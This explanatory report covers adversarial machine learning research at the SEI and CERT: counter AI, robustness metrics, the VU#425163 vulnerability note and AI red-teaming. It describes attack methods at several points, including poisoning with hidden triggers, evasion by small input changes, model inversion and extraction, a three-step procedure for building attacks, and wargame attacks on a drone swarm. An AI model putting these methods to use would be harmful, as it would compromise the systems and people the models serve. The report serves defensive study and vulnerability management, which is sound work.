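# Adversarial machine learning research at CERT and Nathan VanHoudnos's work on counter AI

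## What is counter AI, and who studies it at CERT?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. A machine learning system learns its behavior from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote, so an attacker who can alter the data can often alter the behavior, sometimes without breaking into any computer. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a Carnegie Mellon University research center funded mainly by the US Department of Defense, call the offensive side of this field "counter AI" and study it to defend AI systems.

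The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the SEI's cybersecurity division, CERT, receives reports of software flaws. Its staff tell vendors about a flaw and arrange fixes before the flaw becomes public, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They then publish a vulnerability note, an advisory whose number begins with VU#. A note can cover one product, many products, or no particular product, as with VU#425163, which concerns a whole class of learning algorithms.

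A CVE-ID is the standard public identifier for a known vulnerability. Most patching tools and rules depend on it, so routine security work tends to miss flaws that lack one. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability broadly, as any conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a written or unwritten security policy, whether or not they result from a programming mistake.

### Learn, do and reveal

The SEI sorts attacks on machine learning by whether they make the system learn, do, or reveal the wrong thing. The SEI Blog's *The Challenge of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) presents these categories to general readers, and a teaching script for students (Software Engineering Institute, 2023) uses nearly the same text.

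Data poisoning is a learn attack. In the SEI's example, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small visual mark, to the training data of a model that classifies traffic signs. The trained model then classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the trigger is present. An attacker can also poison a foundation model and post it for download without choosing a victim in advance, and any model built on it can inherit the trigger.

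Evasion is a "do" attack that changes a model's input and leaves its training alone. The SEI illustrates it with an example from Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, who took a picture of a panda that a model classified correctly and added calculated noise too faint for a person to notice. The model then classified the picture as a gibbon. Stickers on a real stop sign can similarly cause a car's vision system to misclassify it.

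As an example of a reveal attack, the SEI describes a model inversion experiment by Matt Fredrikson and colleagues on a model trained on photographs of faces. The attacker gives the model random noise, reads its confidence score for a particular person, and repeatedly adjusts the noise to raise that score. The noise gradually turns into a face. Human observers matched that face to the original person with more than 80 percent accuracy, although the attacker had never seen the photographs. In model extraction, another reveal attack, the attacker sends the model queries, records the outputs, and uses them to build a duplicate.

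The SEI has credited this scheme to two different sources. The student script refers readers to an earlier SEI white paper, *Robust and Secure AI* (2021), by Barmer, Dzombak, Gaston and colleagues. The institute's *Research Review 2021* instead credits a person, calling the scheme "the Beieler taxonomy" in its entry for a project run by the SEI researcher Nathan VanHoudnos. That entry also treats learn, do and reveal as three security policies that a system should enforce. This wording brings the scheme close to CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, since a sign classifier with a hidden trigger violates a policy that its owner certainly holds, even if it is unwritten.

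### Counter AI in three steps

In January 2025 VanHoudnos and Matthew Butkovic, the SEI's technical director for risk and resilience, gave a webcast called *Exploring the Fundamentals of Counter AI*. According to the SEI Webcasts description, its premise is that nobody can understand how to defend AI without understanding how to attack it, and counter AI is the practice of attacking it. One reason for starting with attacks, found in the 2021 review, is that an attacker needs to violate only one security policy, while the defender has to enforce all of them.

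An SEI white paper turns the idea into a three-step procedure, which the security firm PythiaCyber quoted at length in *Is The Hottest Thing In AI Part Of Your Cybersecurity Process?* (2025).

The attacker begins by modeling the target, which requires either access to the real system in the setting where it operates or enough information to build a proxy, a stand-in that probably shares the target's weaknesses. That information can be quite limited. One example in a webinar from CSIAC (2022), a Defense Department center for cybersecurity information, was an adversary who predicts how the other side conducts surveillance and guesses from that what AI the surveillance uses. An attacker can build a proxy more directly through model extraction, so a reveal attack can serve as preparation for a do attack.

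Next the attacker trains the counter on the model. The attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the data, or, in the white paper's words, "trains the data". In ordinary training, a program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a measure of error, called the loss, while the data stay fixed.

The loss of a model with parameters θ on an input x whose correct answer is y can be written L(θ, x, y). The developer looks for the θ that makes L small across the whole training set. An attacker attempting evasion takes θ as given and looks for a small change δ to the input that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) large. Both can search by following the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest; the developer computes it for the parameters and the attacker for the input. Somebody who can train a model therefore already has most of the skills needed for an evasion attack. The attacker changes the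 input because an attacker can rarely alter a model in service but can often choose what its camera picks up.

Model inversion follows the same pattern, except that the attacker raises a confidence score instead of the loss. Poisoning fits less well because the model's parameters change as it learns from the poisoned data. The attacker presumably holds constant the model's design and the way its owner trains it.

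The last step is testing. A developer tests a trained model on hold-out data, which are examples not used in training, because good results on familiar examples may not carry over to new ones. An attacker has a similar problem, since a pattern that defeats one proxy may exploit a quirk of that proxy and fail against the real target. In the white paper, the attacker therefore tests the finished counter in several contexts and on several hold-out models, which were not used to build it. Success across them is evidence that the attack exploits a weakness the models share. Without direct access to the target, this is about the best evidence an attacker can get before using the attack for real.

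The SEI has promised much less on defense. In its 2023 post, it describes a race in which one group proposes a defense and another breaks it, with few proven solutions that generalize. It does not list a remedy for each attack, arguing that too many factors determine whether a defense works. It advises testing for robustness, meaning how well a system keeps performing while someone manipulates its inputs or training data. The evaluator should first state the attacker's goal, a realistic set of capabilities, and how much the attacker knows about the system. Each evaluation should build on earlier ones and still represent a motivated adversary, so that it does not focus too narrowly on one kind of error. Other people should be able to reproduce the results. This advice helps an organization find out whether a defense works, but offers rather little to one that has no defense yet.

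### Other uses of the term

The SEI uses "counter AI" for work in which AI is the target, but elsewhere the term can mean nearly the opposite, with AI as the attacker's tool. In *Booz Allen testing finds counter AI an effective defense*, Aaron Sant-Miller of the consulting firm Booz Allen uses it for deception against attackers who use AI. Sant-Miller places this in the tradition of the honeypot, a trap for intruders, and cites Clifford Stoll, who in 1986 used fake defense files to keep a hacker connected to the computers of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Payne, Friar and Smedley (2024) also studied attackers' use of AI in *Counter-AI Offensive Tools and Techniques*. Their research for CSIAC found that AI defensive tools were the best way to counter AI offensive tools.

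CSIAC's own usage is not settled. A slide in its 2022 webinar, "System-Level Counter-AI Defenses," covers adversarial attacks on AI systems, and the phrase could mean defenses that are a form of counter AI or defenses against it. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* is closer to the SEI's usage. Its examples are data poisoning and a pattern on a military vehicle that leads a drone's vision system to classify the vehicle as civilian infrastructure. One PythiaCyber post uses both senses. It lists counter-AI among the countermeasures to deception, then quotes a white paper that uses "counter" to mean the attack.

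### VanHoudnos, CERT and the AI Division

VanHoudnos trained as a statistician. His ScholarLink profile, *Dr. Nathan Vanhoudnos*, lists a doctorate in statistics and public policy from Carnegie Mellon and a first degree in mathematics and physics from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. The profile is a weak source, since it also lists him as an assistant professor, while the SEI's documents list him as research staff. In the 2021 review he is a senior machine learning research scientist and the principal investigator of "Train, but Verify", a project that ran from fiscal year 2020 to 2022. Fredrikson, of the face experiment, was one of its outside collaborators. The January 2025 webcast lists VanHoudnos as a senior machine learning researcher. In September 2025 he still gave the SEI as his affiliation in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a paper he wrote with Sinha, Grimes and colleagues.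 The paper argues that AI red-teaming (simulating an adversary's attacks to help the defenders) is a specialized form of the red-teaming already used in cybersecurity. The bibliography *Nathan M. VanHoudnos* on the csauthors site lists at least seven papers between 2018 and 2025.

None of VanHoudnos's three SEI titles and affiliations includes a division. ScholarLink describes his work as machine learning for cybersecurity, including threat analysis and vulnerability analysis. CERT works in these areas, but that doesn't establish which part of the SEI he works in. Running one project also doesn't mean he heads a program. Thomas Scanlon leads the CERT Data Science program, according to *Dr. Thomas P. Scanlon*, a speaker biography from ISC2, the security professionals' association.

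Much of the SEI's adversarial machine learning work is done in its AI Division, which is separate from CERT. The 2023 post and the student script both present the work of that division's Adversarial Machine Learning Lab. The Secure AI Lab is also in the AI Division, and the SEI job advertisement *Senior Machine Learning Engineer* describes the lab's purpose in the same terms of learn, do and reveal. CERT helps handle flaws through CERT/CC and the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which the SEI announced in November 2023.

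CERT also does its own research on attacks against AI. In March 2026, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) of CERT Data Science presented *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, which describes a wargame about a drone swarm that guards the perimeter of a military base. One human operator supervises the swarm through an AI agent, and a computer vision model supplies the detections. The defenders, the Blue team, used STPA-Sec, a security analysis method that starts from the losses a system must prevent and works back to the hazards that lead to them, the unsafe control actions behind those hazards, and the attacks that could cause those actions. The attackers, the Red team, used a modified version of the method. Their knowledge of the system was incomplete, so they worked out what any such system would have to do, such as plan a route, avoid obstacles and report what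 it finds. Every responsibility they identified existed in Blue's design.

Red came up with 21 potential attacks. Twenty were relevant to Blue's system, Blue had failed to anticipate 11, and 10 succeeded at least in part. Three of them had the same aim, to stop a drone from raising an alert about an intruder:

- Red disguised its people as friendly forces. This failed, because Blue identified its own people with AprilTags, printed markers that a camera can recognize.
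- Red put adversarial patches on its people, patterns designed to make the vision model miss them. Blue had considered adversarial training and input processing as mitigations, and the exercise could not settle whether they would be enough. The slides give the outcome as "Practical red teaming required".
- Red created ambiguous signatures elsewhere. The drones automatically investigate such things, so one left its planned route and missed the real threat. Blue had no mitigation, and the attack succeeded.

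The undecided case most resembles counter AI in the white paper's sense. It also shows why the third step is there, because whether a patch works depends on the particular models and conditions, and discussion cannot settle that. The successful attack required no training and exploited a sensible rule about investigating whatever is unclear. Walsh and colleagues deliberately look beyond the model. They cite 2025 SEI research by Sinha, which found that red teams working on generative AI concentrate on the model, neglect the surrounding system and seldom connect their attacks to real harm. The percentages deserve little weight, since they count one team's ideas for attacking one imaginary system.

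An imaginary system is also typical of what the SEI can show in public. The Defense Department pays Carnegie Mellon to operate the institute under a contract whose number appears in both the student script and *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), an SEI paper. Both documents and the wargame slides are marked "Distribution Statement A", which means that anyone may share them. Tom Longstaff, the SEI's chief technology officer, introduced the 2021 review as a guide to the institute's public projects that year, so it leaves out any restricted work. The review mentions, without naming them, department systems that make high-stakes decisions and learned from sensitive data, so an attacker might want to make them do the wrong thing or reveal the wrong thing. These publications establish who pays for the research and which kinds of attack it covers, but they do not identify any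 fielded military system that SEI researchers have attacked or describe the results of any such attack.

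## How have SEI researchers measured and tested the robustness of AI systems?

The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) provides a measure of how much an attack harms a model, which evaluators need to compare two models under attack. The paper lists no authors, only a contact, Eliezer Kanal, and names no division. It probably came from CERT, because it gives CERT's web address beside the SEI's and the AI Division did not yet exist. In September 2021, a webcast notice from the Software Engineering Institute (2021) still described that division as recently launched.

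### The robustness ratio

The definition starts from utility, which is whatever the user wants from the algorithm, such as accuracy or a low rate of false alarms. Write A for the algorithm, X for its data, M for a manipulation of the data and U for utility. Then:

Robustness(A, X, M) = U(A, M(X)) / U(A, X)

A score of 1 means the manipulation does no harm, and a score of 0 means it leaves the algorithm useless. The SEI lets the user choose U, so two organizations can correctly give the same model different scores under the same attack.

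A full comparison of k algorithms under m manipulations takes k × m experiments, one for each pair. Five algorithms and 200 manipulations would need 1,000 experiments, and each new manipulation would add five more. The results form a grid that shows which algorithms are weak against which manipulations. Choosing a single winner requires reducing each algorithm's scores to one number. The SEI suggests an average, perhaps weighted by how likely or important each manipulation is. An average works well enough for accidents, but an attacker will look for the manipulation that does the most damage, so the lowest score can matter more.

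The ratio can also rank models in the wrong order, because a poor model has less accuracy to lose. Suppose an attack reduces one classifier's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.54 and another's from 0.95 to 0.76. The first has a ratio of 0.90 and the second 0.80, so the first counts as more robust. But the second is more accurate both with and without the attack, so it is the better choice on these figures.

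The same paper includes a better way to choose a model, which is to compare expected utilities. If q is the probability that someone manipulates a future input, a model's expected utility is q × U(A, M(X)) + (1 − q) × U(A, X). The second classifier has the higher expected utility at every value of q.

Expected utility also shows when it pays to harden a model, that is, to modify it so that manipulation does less damage. The cost of hardening is the utility lost on ordinary inputs, and the benefit is the utility gained on manipulated ones. Hardening pays when:

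benefit > ((1 − q) / q) × cost

The paper's derivation has a sign error, but this final condition is correct. Suppose hardening the second classifier lowers its ordinary accuracy from 0.95 to 0.90 and raises its accuracy under attack from 0.76 to 0.86. The loss is 0.05 and the gain is 0.10, so hardening improves overall accuracy only if attackers manipulate more than a third of the inputs. Few systems are attacked that often. If attacks are nearly certain, though, hardening can be worthwhile even when it greatly reduces ordinary accuracy and only slightly improves accuracy under attack.

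All of this is a proposal, and the SEI reported no experiments in the paper that would show whether one algorithm is more robust than another. It acknowledged that q may be unknown and suggested repeating the calculation over a range of values. It also left out attacks that extract confidential training data, because they do not make the model's predictions worse. A model could therefore score a perfect 1 and still reveal confidential data to an attacker.

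### Robustness and security policy

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, drafted a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, IR 8269, and asked for public comment. In January 2020, three SEI researchers, Jonathan Spring, April Galyardt and VanHoudnos, responded with *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, which addressed what counts as harm. They urged NIST to describe attacks in terms of security policies, the rules about what a particular system must protect.

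They gave the example of a model that counts the people in a video frame and can save a small picture of each one. One customer uses it at a door that requires a badge and a PIN. If the model misses somebody there, an intruder can follow an employee in. The saved pictures help auditors. A pharmacy chain uses the same model to count customers in line. Missing a customer there only makes the staffing figures wrong, but the saved pictures violate the customers' privacy.

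Suppose the model makes mistakes when people wear winter hats. This is a security flaw at the door but only a robustness problem in the pharmacy, where the policy does not require an accurate count. That remains true in the pharmacy even if somebody designs a hat to fool the model. A single robustness score for this model would mean very different things for the two customers' security.

The researchers made three other requests:

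- **Cover the whole operation.** They distinguished six sets of data in a working system, including the benchmark data that its owner uses to check it in service. An adversary who tampers with the benchmark can make a failing model look healthy, and the draft had no name for this. An evaluator therefore has to protect the test as well as the model.
- **Look beyond classification.** The draft defined poisoning as a way to increase misclassified samples, which left out attacks on systems that group data without labels.
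- **Use established cybersecurity terms.** The draft had no entry for "security policy", and it used "attack" for what NIST elsewhere called tactics, techniques and procedures.

NIST has since made some progress on the last request. It plans to publish "overlays", sets of security controls for particular uses of AI, such as agents. The overlays take their controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalog, and also draw on NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. This is weak evidence that the SEI persuaded NIST, which publishes both documents and has its own reasons to connect them. The plan also doesn't show how much the definitions in the taxonomy changed.

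The comments don't mention a division, but they almost certainly predate the AI Division. Spring also wrote comments on software supply chains for CERT/CC, which links him, but not his co-authors, to CERT.

### From a ratio to a research program

VanHoudnos also co-wrote the white paper *Robust and Secure AI*. According to ExecutiveGov (2021), it focuses on tools and processes for testing AI systems, on making systems and their components more robust, and on designing for the security problems of modern AI. It sets an agenda and reports no measurements. SEI slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2021) list robustness among several qualities that developers have to trade off, along with accuracy, computing requirements and ease of interpretation. The white paper is more closely tied to the AI Division than to CERT. Rachel Dzombak and Matt Gaston, who co-wrote it, presented the new division's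 plans in September 2021, and "robust and secure" AI was one of the division's stated aims. But the paper came out by July, so it may be slightly older than the division.

Turri, Dzombak and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy*, showed why an evaluator has to know the mission before choosing a measure of utility. Their example is a system that detects vehicles from overhead. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms can overwhelm a user who has to decide quickly. In long-term surveillance, the user has more time to check alarms, and missed vehicles are the greater worry.

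The group, which included VanHoudnos, also advised testing throughout development and checking that a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. They thought traditional methods could estimate the impact of a loss, but called estimating its likelihood "an open challenge". That likelihood depends on q, which determines whether hardening is worthwhile, so five years after the 2017 paper SEI researchers still had no good way to find q. The 2022 paper lists only the institute as the authors' affiliation.

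VanHoudnos's project "Train, but Verify" used the same policy-based view of attacks as the NIST comments, and it apparently began before the AI Division existed. The *Research Review 2021* lists staff under the institute as a whole, so it does not show whether the project belonged to CERT.

Two other projects in the review studied failures that can happen without an attacker. Grace Lewis's team studied models whose results get worse as the data they process in use drifts away from their training data. The team built one program to train an object detection model, another to produce a drifted version of a data set, and a third to run the experiment and calculate the metrics. This setup is much like the 2017 ratio, with drift in place of the adversary. Eric Heim's team worked on models that can detect when they are likely to be wrong. In the team's example, a robot with less than 50 percent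 confidence that a truck is friendly can mark it as unknown or move to get a better view.

The SEI now uses "robustness" even more broadly. Its free AI Robustness tool helps federal agencies detect bias, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust*.

### Red-teaming the whole system

The 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues shifts testing from the model to the system around it. Anusha Sinha and Keltin Grimes of the SEI contributed equally, and VanHoudnos is the third SEI author. Michael Feffer, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Hoda Heidari are at Carnegie Mellon, and James Lucassen is independent. The SEI authors do not list which division they work in.

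They argue that attackers will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it lies in the AI or in ordinary software, so a team that tests only one of the two imitates an attacker poorly. Cyber red teams already have written rules of engagement, methods for modeling realistic adversaries, established disclosure procedures and well-maintained tools, and AI red teams know how models fail. They would combine the two within cyber red-teaming, which has already expanded to cover cloud services and internet-connected devices.

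They rely on an earlier SEI review, mostly by the same people, of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported pre-engagement planning, scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploitation of conventional software. This is good evidence that the two research literatures are separate, but weaker evidence about working teams, which do much that they never publish. The researchers also did not test whether a combined team finds more than a separate one.

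Several of their recommendations would change how a team conducts a test:

- Before the test, the team and the system's owner agree on its scope, the adversary to imitate and who will disclose any flaws.
- The team ranks possible targets by the damage an attack would do and how likely it is.
- Tests of the AI include repeated trials under varied conditions, since a model's failures may be rare or unpredictable.
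- The report treats a flaw that nobody can patch as a class, and records each affected implementation as a separate vulnerability.

Sinha and colleagues make the last recommendation because they saw little progress on some flaws. Researchers had studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for over a decade without finding a general fix. Sinha and colleagues compare these attacks with Spectre, a family of processor weaknesses that manufacturers can make harder to exploit but cannot fully remove. They advise designers to assume the model is insecure and build several layers of protection around it.

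Opponents of the merger think that AI differs too much from software, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Some want separate disclosure centers for AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that AI and software have the same kinds of vulnerabilities, even if the systems themselves differ in kind. This overstates the similarity, since elsewhere in the paper they describe failures unlike ordinary software bugs, and harms that call for psychologists, such as damage to users' mental health. Their better argument is that components that are each secure can still form an insecure system, which is a reason to test them together even if they differ.

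Other researchers have made similar complaints. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, had already questioned what AI red-teaming means and how it relates to conventional red-teaming. *AI Red Teaming*, a post from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treats it as part of the testing that software engineers have done for more than four decades. Baksh (2024), in *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI*, reported that Jonathan Spring, by then the agency's deputy chief AI officer, co-wrote the post, so that agreement is not fully independent. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), who work outside the SEI, also found too much attention to flaws in individual models in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They would widen the test further to include users and social effects.

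### Managing the risk without robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that, for most companies, a robust model may be a waste of money if the surrounding system can stop an attack.

Their calculation resembles the SEI's from 2017. In it, a is the normal model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and q is, as before, the share of inputs that attackers manipulate. If every attack fools the normal model, none fools the robust one, and all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is worth having only if z is less than q × a. The SEI's inequality gives the same answer, with a − z as the benefit and z as the cost. If the normal model is 95 percent accurate and attackers manipulate 1 percent of its inputs, the robust version must be more than 94.05 percent accurate. Training the robust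 version can also take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing.

Raff and colleagues would spend the money on other defenses. A company can cryptographically sign its training data and labels so that it can detect later tampering. It can require a credit card or a security key before anyone uses the model, and retrain regularly so that old attacks become less effective. It can also check a random sample of predictions by hand, which limits how large q can plausibly be. These measures partly answer the question the SEI left open.

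The two groups agree more than the title of the 2023 paper suggests, since Sinha and colleagues also advise against relying on a perfectly secure model. They differ mainly over how common and how costly attacks are. Raff and colleagues write about "the average entity" and base their ratings of each type of attack partly on their own judgment. They rate poisoning as unrealistic in most cases. But the SEI gives the example of a company downloading a foundation model that somebody has already poisoned, and signatures on the company's own data would not help in that case.

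The result also depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful, which Raff and colleagues admit is unrealistic. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable accuracy loss for the robust model in their example rises from 0.95 to about 8.7 percentage points. They accept that robust models are needed when attackers have already stolen the model or its data, or when they can take the product apart, as with antivirus software, which anyone can buy and study.

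Military equipment can meet both conditions, since an enemy may capture a drone with the model on board. Its q is also unusually hard to estimate, because a system might face no attacks for years and then many in the first week of a war. Checking its peacetime predictions would therefore be a poor way to judge whether hardening was worthwhile.

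## Can a flaw in a learning algorithm be treated as a software vulnerability?

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, about gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, rather than about a product. Allen Householder, Jonathan Spring, VanHoudnos and Oren Wright wrote the note. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) called it the first vulnerability note on attacks against machine learning systems.

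The central claim is that an attacker who can influence the inputs of a model trained this way can make it misclassify them and choose the wrong answer it gives. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, finding a suitable input took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers. Attackers needed less effort if they had more access to the model or its data.

The note includes three examples of the possible harm. An attacker who controls an audio clip can choose the words that speech recognition software transcribes from it. Someone wearing specially made eyeglass frames can make a face recognition system identify them as a person of their choice, across many photographs and in different lighting. In March 2019, researchers on a closed course used stickers on the road to make a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. In January 2020, researchers demonstrated similar attacks with projected images, which could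 come from a drone.

Two standard parts of the note are mostly empty. CERT/CC notified and listed no vendors because the flaw belongs to no particular product. The note also shows a base score of 0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, but this is because every underlying metric was left blank, not because the flaw was judged harmless.

### The formal statement

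CERT/CC defined the flaw for classification. An input is a feature vector x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and y is its label. The letter f stands for a family of functions, here neural networks, and the parameters θ pick out one member of the family. L is the loss, as before, and E is the average over inputs and labels. Ideally the developer would find the parameters with the lowest average loss:

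θ* = argmin over θ of E[L(f(θ, x), y)]

For a neural network this often takes too much computation, so the developer settles for a good enough approximation, θ̂. Suppose the developer finds θ̂ by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters using the gradient on a small random sample of the data. According to CERT/CC, somebody can then take an input x that the model labels y and find a second input x′ such that:

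- the difference between x and x′ is smaller than ε, and
- the model gives x′ a different label, y′.

Here ε, which CERT/CC described as "some arbitrary" value, limits the size of the change, and y′ can be any label the attacker wants.

### A test with a thousand features

A linear classifier, which is much simpler than a neural network, is enough to test this wording. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. If the total, called the score, is above zero, the input gets one label; otherwise, it gets the other. Suppose the classifier has 1,000 features, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and one input scores +2.

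The attacker moves every feature by 0.03 against its weight, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move lowers the score by 0.003, so together they lower it by 3, to −1, and the label flips. If the features are pixel brightnesses on a scale from 0 to 1, a person would hardly notice the change. To flip the label by changing a single feature, the attacker would have to move it by more than 20. Models with many inputs are easy to fool partly because small changes add up when they all move the score in the same direction.

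If the attacker moves each feature by only 0.01, the score falls by 1, to +1, and the label stays the same. No other changes within that limit would lower the score further, since every feature has already moved in the direction that lowers it. This input keeps its label under any change of less than 0.02 per feature, so ε cannot be arbitrarily small. The same is true of any neural network whose output varies continuously, unless the input lies exactly on the border between two labels.

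"Some arbitrary" could also mean that ε is as large as the attacker needs. The statement is then true but nearly trivial, because a large enough change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the model's answer should change. The security problem is that changes too small for a person to notice or care about often make the model give a wrong answer.

The statement also doesn't specify how to measure the change. An attacker who changes 30 of the 1,000 features by 1 each also lowers the score by 3, and leaves the other 97 percent of the input unchanged. This attack resembles the eyeglass frames and the road stickers more than faint noise across a whole picture does.

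These calculations don't depend on how the classifier got its weights. They would be the same if a statistician had solved for the weights exactly, so that θ̂ equals θ*, or typed them in by hand. CERT/CC was therefore wrong to write that the vulnerability "results from using gradient descent". *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) includes decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers among the models that attackers can easily fool, and developers normally build both without gradient descent. A company that replaced its neural network with a decision tree because of VU#425163 could still have the problem.

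CERT/CC could reply that it limited the note to this one flaw. It acknowledged that there are other kinds of attack, and machine learning systems trained in other ways. It never claimed that other models were safe, and it had good reason to start with such a common training method. This defends the note's scope, but not its account of the cause or its loose use of ε. Those mistakes probably did little practical harm, since neither recommended defense involves giving up gradient descent.

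### The two recommended defenses

CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution and advised using two partial ones together. One is adversarial training, in which the developer manipulates examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly anyway. In the notation above, the developer minimizes the worst loss an attacker could cause within a limit, instead of the ordinary loss:

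min over θ of E[max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(θ, x + δ), y)]

Suppose this gave the linear classifier weights half as large, some with different signs, and the input still scored +2. Moving every feature by 0.03 would then lower the score by only 1.5, and the label would not change. An attacker could still change it by moving each feature slightly more than 0.04. CERT/CC wrote that adversarial training makes attacks significantly harder but does not guarantee protection. It also told developers to test their models against known attacks with free software libraries such as Cleverhans and Foolbox. It rejected two other proposals, pre-processing the data and obscuring the gradient, because they fail once the attacker knows about them.

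The other defense is defense in depth, which means surrounding the model with protections, as with any other software. This can work because engineers can sometimes build a secure system from vulnerable parts, although no method guarantees it, as Spring, Galyardt and VanHoudnos had explained in the comments to NIST that the Software Engineering Institute published.

Defense in depth has held up well. Sinha and colleagues still recommended it in 2025. They also described the lack of a general fix, which supports CERT/CC's caution about adversarial training. Their paper does not settle whether adversarial training is still "the only well-tested defense", as CERT/CC called it in 2020, but there is now far more research to test that claim against. In slides on NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Apostol Vassilev reported that a July 2024 search of one preprint server found more than 11,354 articles on adversarial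 machine learning since 2021.

Raff and colleagues stressed the high cost of adversarial training, but they were mostly writing about companies that rarely face adversaries. CERT/CC's note recommended it for models that have to accept input from adversaries, so the cost is a weaker objection to the note than it may seem.

### What if the flaw had a CVE-ID?

VU#425163 has no CVE-ID. Spring, Galyardt, Householder and VanHoudnos considered what would change if flaws like it had one in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, presented at a workshop in October 2020. A CVE-ID matters in the US government because when federal rules tell civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE-ID. The four also hoped a shared identifier would get machine learning researchers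 and security staff talking to each other.

They sorted vulnerabilities into four levels of abstraction:

- **Configuration:** somebody sets up sound software insecurely, for example by letting every user of a Linux machine alter its system programs.
- **Implementation:** one product's code contains a mistake. Most CVE-IDs are for flaws like this, including one in the machine learning library TensorFlow.
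- **Protocol:** the rules that devices use to communicate, such as Bluetooth, contain a mistake, and every product that follows them has it too.
- **Algorithm:** the underlying mathematical procedure is flawed, and so is every protocol or product that relies on it.

VU#425163 describes an algorithm flaw. Such flaws rarely get CVE-IDs, but CVE-2004-2761 is a precedent. It covers MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file. Attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint, so a matching fingerprint no longer proves that a file is genuine.

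MD5 is an imperfect precedent for gradient descent. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published MD5's specification and can act as the algorithm's owner. Nobody owns gradient descent, and the basic version for neural networks dates from the late 1980s. Engineers could also replace MD5 with a stronger algorithm that did the same job, but Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent.

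### Six services, two thought experiments

Security teams divide vulnerability management into six services: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. The researchers went through all six twice, imagining CVE-IDs first for algorithms and then for trained models. To illustrate a model flaw, they used a T-shirt that Xu and colleagues had made, printed with a pattern that kept two object detectors from recognizing its wearer as a person. They named the flaw's imaginary identifier "CVE-tee".

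Discovery would change least, because adversarial machine learning researchers, who had published over 1,900 papers since 2014, would start to count as people who find vulnerabilities. Each distinct algorithm would get its own CVE-ID even if it shared a type of flaw with another, as two web browsers do now. Trained models raise the question of how long a model must exist before it should get an identifier. Some versions last only for part of a training run, while the YOLOv2 detector that the T-shirt fooled had been available since 2016. The researchers also thought that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defenses, so every machine learning product would ship with an open CVE-ID. They saw some benefit in that, as a warning to use such models carefully.

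When reports arrive, analysts have to decide which are urgent. For this step, Spring and colleagues filled in the CVSS severity form that the note had left blank. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case. An attacker might reach the model over a network, automate the attack, and need neither a password nor any action by a user. The effects could spread beyond the model to a whole car, corrupting the car's decisions and crashing it. Even with no loss of confidential information, the score is 10.0, the maximum.

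The researchers did not believe this score. An algorithm has so many uses that "reasonable worst case" hardly limits anything, and they suspected that CVSS was the wrong tool. Trained models would mostly score above 9.0 too, and there are far more models than algorithms, so analysts could face many critical reports with no good way to rank them.

Analysis depends on knowing which products contain the flaw. Companies already struggle to track the software libraries inside their products, and a vendor may refuse to reveal its algorithm, calling it a trade secret. The researchers also knew of no public discussion, after 15 years of research, of how to build a system that isolates a vulnerable algorithm from attackers. A model flaw is easier to work on because it is specific. To counter the T-shirt, a site could make everyone wear a uniform and have people enforce the rule, or it could switch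 to infrared cameras and a model trained on infrared images, since a heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed one.

Coordination would be awkward for both algorithms and models. The academics who found the flaws would wonder why they needed an identifier for something they had known about for years, and CERT/CC has no list of the products that use a given algorithm or model. Researchers might also see a CVE-ID for a model as a mark against their work and stop sharing models publicly. The CERT researchers still thought cooperation was possible. They pointed to medical devices, where regulators, manufacturers and security teams had gradually learned to work together, and to OpenAI, which released its GPT-2 language model in stages over six months.

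They predicted a conflict over disclosure but not how it would be resolved. Coordinated disclosure is the norm in security, but machine learning researchers usually publish without warning anybody, and academics under pressure to publish quickly may not want to wait for a fix. This applies equally to flaws in algorithms and flaws in models.

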